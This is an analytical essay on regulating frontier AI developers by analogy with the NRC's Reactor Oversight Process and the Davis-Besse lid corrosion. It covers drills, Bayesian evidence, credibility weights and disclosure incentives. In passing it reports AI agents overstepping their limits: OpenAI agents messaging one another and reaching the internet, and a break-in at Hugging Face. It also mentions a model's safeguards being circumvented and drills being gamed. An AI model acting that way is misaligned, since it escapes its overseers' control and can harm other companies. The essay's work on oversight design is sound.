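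### How the Reactor Oversight Process works

The process covers seven areas of reactor safety, radiation protection and security. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), a watchdog group, reactor owners report nearly 20 performance indicators every quarter, including how much coolant is leaking. NRC inspectors, at least two of whom are based at each site, add findings about failures in how the owner runs the plant. Both kinds of evidence are color-coded by safety significance: Green (very low), White (low), Yellow (moderate) or Red (high).

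An "action matrix" then links the colors to a response. The table summarizes the current version, from the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026).

| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything Green, apart from White findings the owner identified itself | Routine inspections |
| 2 | Other White results | Inspects the owner's analysis of the causes |
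| 3 | One Yellow | Also checks for itself how far the problem extends |
| 4 | Two or more Yellows, or one Red | Inspects the plant broadly, including its safety culture; may order a shutdown |
| 5 | No reasonable assurance that the owner can or will protect the public | Orders a shutdown |

If a plant's indicator turns White and recovers the next quarter, the plant still stays in column 2 until inspectors are satisfied that the owner has dealt with the cause. A bad result therefore leads to an inquiry that ends only when there is evidence of control. NRC staff may depart from the matrix only with the approval of the agency's top staff official, who must tell the commissioners.

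The previous system graded each reactor only about once every two years. Low grades could put a reactor on a Watch List, but according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reactor Oversight Process*, the NRC then did little more than observe. The Dresden plant in Illinois was on the list for nearly eight of the system's last ten years.

The new process still finds many problems late. Gavrilas (2025) reports in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* that NRC staff reviewed the 84 findings more serious than Green from 2015 to 2024. In 65% of cases, the problem had become apparent on its own, or inspectors had found it by responding to an event, following up an owner's report or sampling how the plant fixes its problems. Nieh (2025) writes in *Commissioner Nieh's comments on SECY-25-0045* that the process was "not designed to be a predictive program".

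### What the indicators showed at Davis-Besse

On March 5, 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid in coolant leaking from a cracked nozzle had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining, which was not designed to withstand the pressure, still held back the coolant. The lining held, so a regulator that counted only accidents would have recorded nothing.

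The plant had also looked good under the new process. According to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, the leakage indicator stays Green up to half the permitted limit, or 0.5 gallons a minute at Davis-Besse. Unexplained leakage was normally below 0.1 gallons a minute but ranged from 0.1 to 0.3 between May 1999 and February 2002, so the indicator remained Green. Tests had shown that a leak too small to measure directly could corrode steel at about four inches a year. At that rate, acid could get through the lid in about 20 months without changing the indicator's color.

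If the new process had existed in 1999, the indicator would have turned White when leakage reached 0.8 gallons a minute that year. Inspectors would have investigated and might have found the cracked nozzle. Or they might have stopped looking after finding the main cause of that year's leakage, a change the plant had made to some valve piping.

NRC inspectors at the plant knew most of what they needed to identify the problem. They knew about the unexplained leakage, and that filters in the radiation monitors, which staff had once changed monthly, were clogging within days with what a laboratory had found to include rust. Plant staff had seen acid deposits on the lid during three consecutive refueling shutdowns. The NRC's senior inspector at the site learned of the deposits in spring 2000 but did not tell his supervisor. He had reviewed the plant's corrosion program favorably the year before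 and trusted it to deal with them, so his confidence in the plant's controls led him to dismiss a bad result.

The old system had also rated Davis-Besse highly, and NRC managers were concentrating on plants with worse ratings. Rating the plant more often made no difference because nobody had connected the leakage, the rust and the deposits. After the discovery, the NRC placed the plant under special oversight, although one of the agency's criteria for this was a significant finding under the new process, which Davis-Besse did not yet have. The NRC later rated the failure Red, according to Nuclear Engineering International. It was not satisfied that the plant's owner had fixed its organizational problems until 2009.

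An AI regulator that copied the process could also set its triggers too high. If only serious harm to outsiders counted, OpenAI would have had a Green rating in May 2026, when its staff first saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The Davis-Besse task force wanted the NRC to consider an indicator for leaks that a plant had identified but not corrected, including how long each had lasted. An AI developer could similarly report known, uncorrected cases of agents overstepping their limits, and how long each had lasted. When OpenAI restarted its evaluations on July 7, such a report would have listed the agents' messaging as uncorrected for six weeks.

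### Adding a control test to the record

The earlier example compared a well-controlled developer, which averages 0.02 severe incidents a year, with a weak one, which averages 0.2. Suppose a regulator also runs an unannounced drill that a well-controlled developer passes 90% of the time and a weak one 30% of the time. A pass triples the odds that the developer is well controlled (0.9/0.3 = 3), so even odds become 3 to 1, or a 75% probability. A clean year multiplies the odds by only about 1.2, while a year with an incident divides them by about nine. The table shows the probability that the developer is well controlled, starting from even odds.

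| | No record yet | After a clean year | After a year with an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drill | 50% | 54% | 10% |
| Passed | 75% | 78% | 25% |
| Failed | 13% | 15% | 2% |

One pass raises the probability as much as about six clean years. Two passes in independent drills raise it to 90%, which would otherwise take about twelve clean years. A developer that passes once and then has an incident needs two more passes to get back to 75%.

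A drill's value depends heavily on how hard it is for a weak developer to pass. If weak developers passed 80% of the time, perhaps because the tester mostly checked documents, a pass would raise the probability to only 53%, slightly less than a clean year would.

These figures assume that the drill and the record are independent among developers of the same kind. For instance, a weak developer that passes must be as likely to have a visible incident as a weak developer that fails. Suppose weak developers pass only by coaching their staff, and those willing to do this also conceal their incidents. A pass and a clean year then give about 75%, the same as the pass alone. Repeated drills can mislead a regulator in a similar way. If a weak developer has learned to recognize the drill, it will pass every time, so ten passes are no stronger evidence than one.

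The NRC's rule for a simple version of this problem is not to count both an indicator and an inspection finding when they have the same underlying cause. An AI regulator could also vary its drills, change the people who run them, and collect incident reports from customers as well as the developer.

### Proposals for AI

For severe risks, a regulator could make control tests a condition of release. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) proposes that the United States vet frontier models and block any that fail, as it does with medicines. The review would check whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, and a regulator could also use drills to test the developer's staff. Developers now submit their models voluntarily to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body whose budget Sexton would raise from $15 million to at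 least $100 million.

Sexton's main complaint is that the government makes these decisions ad hoc. It suspended Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 after another company reported a way around the model's safeguards, rather than after a systematic evaluation. He says the government treated OpenAI very differently, even though OpenAI had a model with similar capabilities. A published action matrix would help because both companies would know in advance which findings lead to which response.

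Ball opposes a central government regulator for practical and political reasons, some of which Sexton accepts. Government agencies can take years to approve a product, while AI developers release models every few months, and a White House could block releases for reasons other than safety. A test at release would also come too late to prevent harm during internal use, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Sexton wants evaluations to run throughout development, so a regulator could require some of them before a developer lets a model work on dangerous tasks internally.

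The results also depend on how many passes the regime requires and whether it allows retakes. With the drill described above, requiring two passes would cut the share of weak developers that get through from 30% to 9%, but would also hold back 19% of the well-controlled ones. If developers could retake a single drill until they passed, about two-thirds of the weak ones would get through within three attempts.

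Incidents and near misses could instead trigger deeper audits. Coglianese and Crum favor adjusting supervision to past performance, and Gavrilas reports that other US agencies already do this when deciding how much to inspect. Such a rule could discourage developers from investigating, the risk Ball and Ramakrishnan warn about. Inspectors may also neglect a firm that has triggered no deeper audits, as Davis-Besse shows. An AI regulator could reserve part of its audit budget for developers and projects it picks at random.

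The NRC inspects every plant for this reason, but it is reconsidering how much routine inspection it needs. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) records that the commissioners want data to support any cuts. A letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questions whether the NRC has adequately evaluated how its many reforms together affect safety.

Liability and insurance suit harms that happen often enough to measure. Alex Pascal, who criticized the White House accord, favors strong liability. Ball considers lawsuits inadequate as the main way to govern frontier AI during the transition to more advanced systems. The National Academies' point about bankruptcy also applies to any disaster whose damages exceed the developer's assets.

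An insurer has to decide how much a developer's own record should affect its premium. Actuaries can use a credibility weight, Z = n/(n + k), where n is the number of years on record. They multiply the developer's own incident rate by Z and the average rate for all developers by 1 − Z, then add the two. To find k, they divide the random variance in a typical developer's yearly incident count by the variance in true rates between developers.

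Suppose half of all developers average 0.02 severe incidents a year and half average 0.2. The overall average is 0.11, which is also the random variance if incidents follow a Poisson process. The variance between developers is 0.09 squared, or 0.0081, so k is about 13.6 years. One year's record then gets a weight of 1/14.6, or about 7%. If incidents were a hundred times as common, the weight would be 88%. For rare incidents, the insurer could use control tests to adjust the other 93% of the estimate rather than assume the developer is average.

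Private overseers could do much of this work under license. Ball proposes certifiers that would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would also license private verifiers. According to Sexton, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model, even one still in development.

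Sexton thinks private overseers might be better insulated from politics but could become "rubber stamps" because the developers they audit would pay them. They would also have more trouble getting classified information. He objects that the bill never requires anyone to decide, before a release, whether to block the model. Ball's plan has a different gap: joining is voluntary. Its protection from lawsuits may attract careful companies but also weakens the pressure liability puts on them.

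A government could judge these overseers partly on results. Suppose an overseer supervises five developers, and they are either all well controlled or all weak. One clean year for all five raises the probability of good control from 50% to 71%, whereas one clean year for a single developer raises it to 54%. That is still weak evidence for renewing a license. The government would learn faster by sending its own team to repeat a sample of the overseer's drills, as the researchers in Gujarat did with pollution readings.

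### Disclosure, paperwork and newcomers

A regime that punishes all incidents gives developers a reason to hide them. Suppose Southwick finds a serious overstep, and reporting it would trigger an audit that costs the company $2 million. If it stays silent, there is a 30% chance that the regulator finds out and orders the same audit. Staying silent would cost $600,000 on average, so Southwick saves money by not reporting. The regulator could replace the audit with a $200,000 follow-up visit for companies that report their own problems. It could also add a $10 million fine for concealment, which would raise the expected cost of silence to $3.6 million.

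Since May 2026, the NRC has rewarded honesty by no longer moving a plant to column 2 for a White finding that its owner identified, although inspectors still review the owner's analysis of the cause. Yellow and Red findings count no matter who identified them. Nieh supported the change as an incentive to find and fix problems early. Another NRC commissioner also approved it but acknowledged potential drawbacks. NRC staff believe that owners identified roughly 20% of White findings over the previous decade, so there is room for improvement, but it is too early to tell whether the rule works.

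Credit for finding a problem should depend on fixing it. Davis-Besse's own workers reported the acid deposits, and a regulator that rewarded reporting alone would have encouraged the owner to keep reporting them without finding the leak.

Rewarding evidence of control can also produce paperwork. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on AI ethics and safety at companies. Companies had adopted more guidelines and toolkits, but staff often lacked the training and support to use them well. Deng and colleagues want regulators to put "substantive accountability" ahead of "procedural compliance". Their evidence describes this gap better than it measures its effects, because 106 of the studies used interviews and only two used controlled experiments.

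Davis-Besse had the same gap. In 1999 the NRC cited the plant after boric acid corroded parts of a valve. The owner revised its corrosion procedure and promised training, but some of the technical staff involved never received it, and the NRC did not go back to check. The NRC also had a procedure for inspecting corrosion programs, but inspectors used it at only 15 reactors in ten years. The agency canceled it for lack of use less than six months before workers found the cavity at Davis-Besse. An AI regulator could guard against this by giving credit only for what it can observe, such as how long a night shift takes to stop an agent.

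New developers, by contrast, may have good controls but no record. Drills help because a newcomer could pass two independent ones within a few weeks. Cost is harder to overcome. Even the cheapest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe would take 3 to 6% of the budget of a company that spends $10 million a year, though it would be trivial for one that spends $1 billion. Ball also warns that a fixed threshold for frontier models will eventually cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply.

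A regulator could limit how much work a newcomer's agents do at first, then raise the limit after each drill the newcomer passes. If its agents did 1% as much work as a large developer's, even a weak newcomer would average only 0.002 severe incidents a year. This would not work for open-weight models, because the developer cannot limit their use.

### Which evidence should count most?

The credibility weight roughly indicates how much a regulator should rely on a developer's record. The table assumes that half of all developers are well controlled and that the others have ten times as many incidents. The frequencies are illustrative.

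| Kind of harm | Example | Average incidents a year | Weight on one year's record | Evidence that should count most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, minor and reversible | An agent misfiles documents | 11 | 88% | Error rates, with outside checks of random logs |
| Occasional and costly, but money can repair it | An agent loses a customer's orders | 1.1 | 42% | Claims and drills about equally |
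| Rare and severe, but staff can stop it | An agent breaks into another company | 0.11 | 7% | Unannounced drills and near misses |
| Very rare, and catastrophic or irreversible | Thieves steal the weights of a dangerous model | 0.011 | 0.7% | Security tests and a safety case before the risk arises |

An incident matters even when the track record has a low weight. With a weight of 7%, a clean year lowers the insurer's estimate for a developer from 0.11 severe incidents a year to about 0.10, while a single incident raises it to about 0.17. For the rarer harms, a regulator should therefore largely ignore clean years but investigate every incident and serious near miss.

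The severity of possible incidents determines how much proof a regulator should demand. A developer that has passed one drill has a 75% chance of being well controlled, so the regulator should expect about 0.065 severe incidents a year. If each costs $10 million, the expected loss is $650,000 a year, and the regulator could allow the system and leave the remaining risk to insurance. If each costs $100 billion, the expected loss is $6.5 billion a year. Even a developer known to be well controlled would cause an expected loss of $2 billion a year, so the regulator would have to demand better controls than either developer in the example has.

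A regulator needs its evidence earlier when a release can't be reversed. It can allow a limited release on the developer's own servers after a few drills and withdraw permission if the results are bad, but it needs all its evidence before a developer publishes a model's weights.
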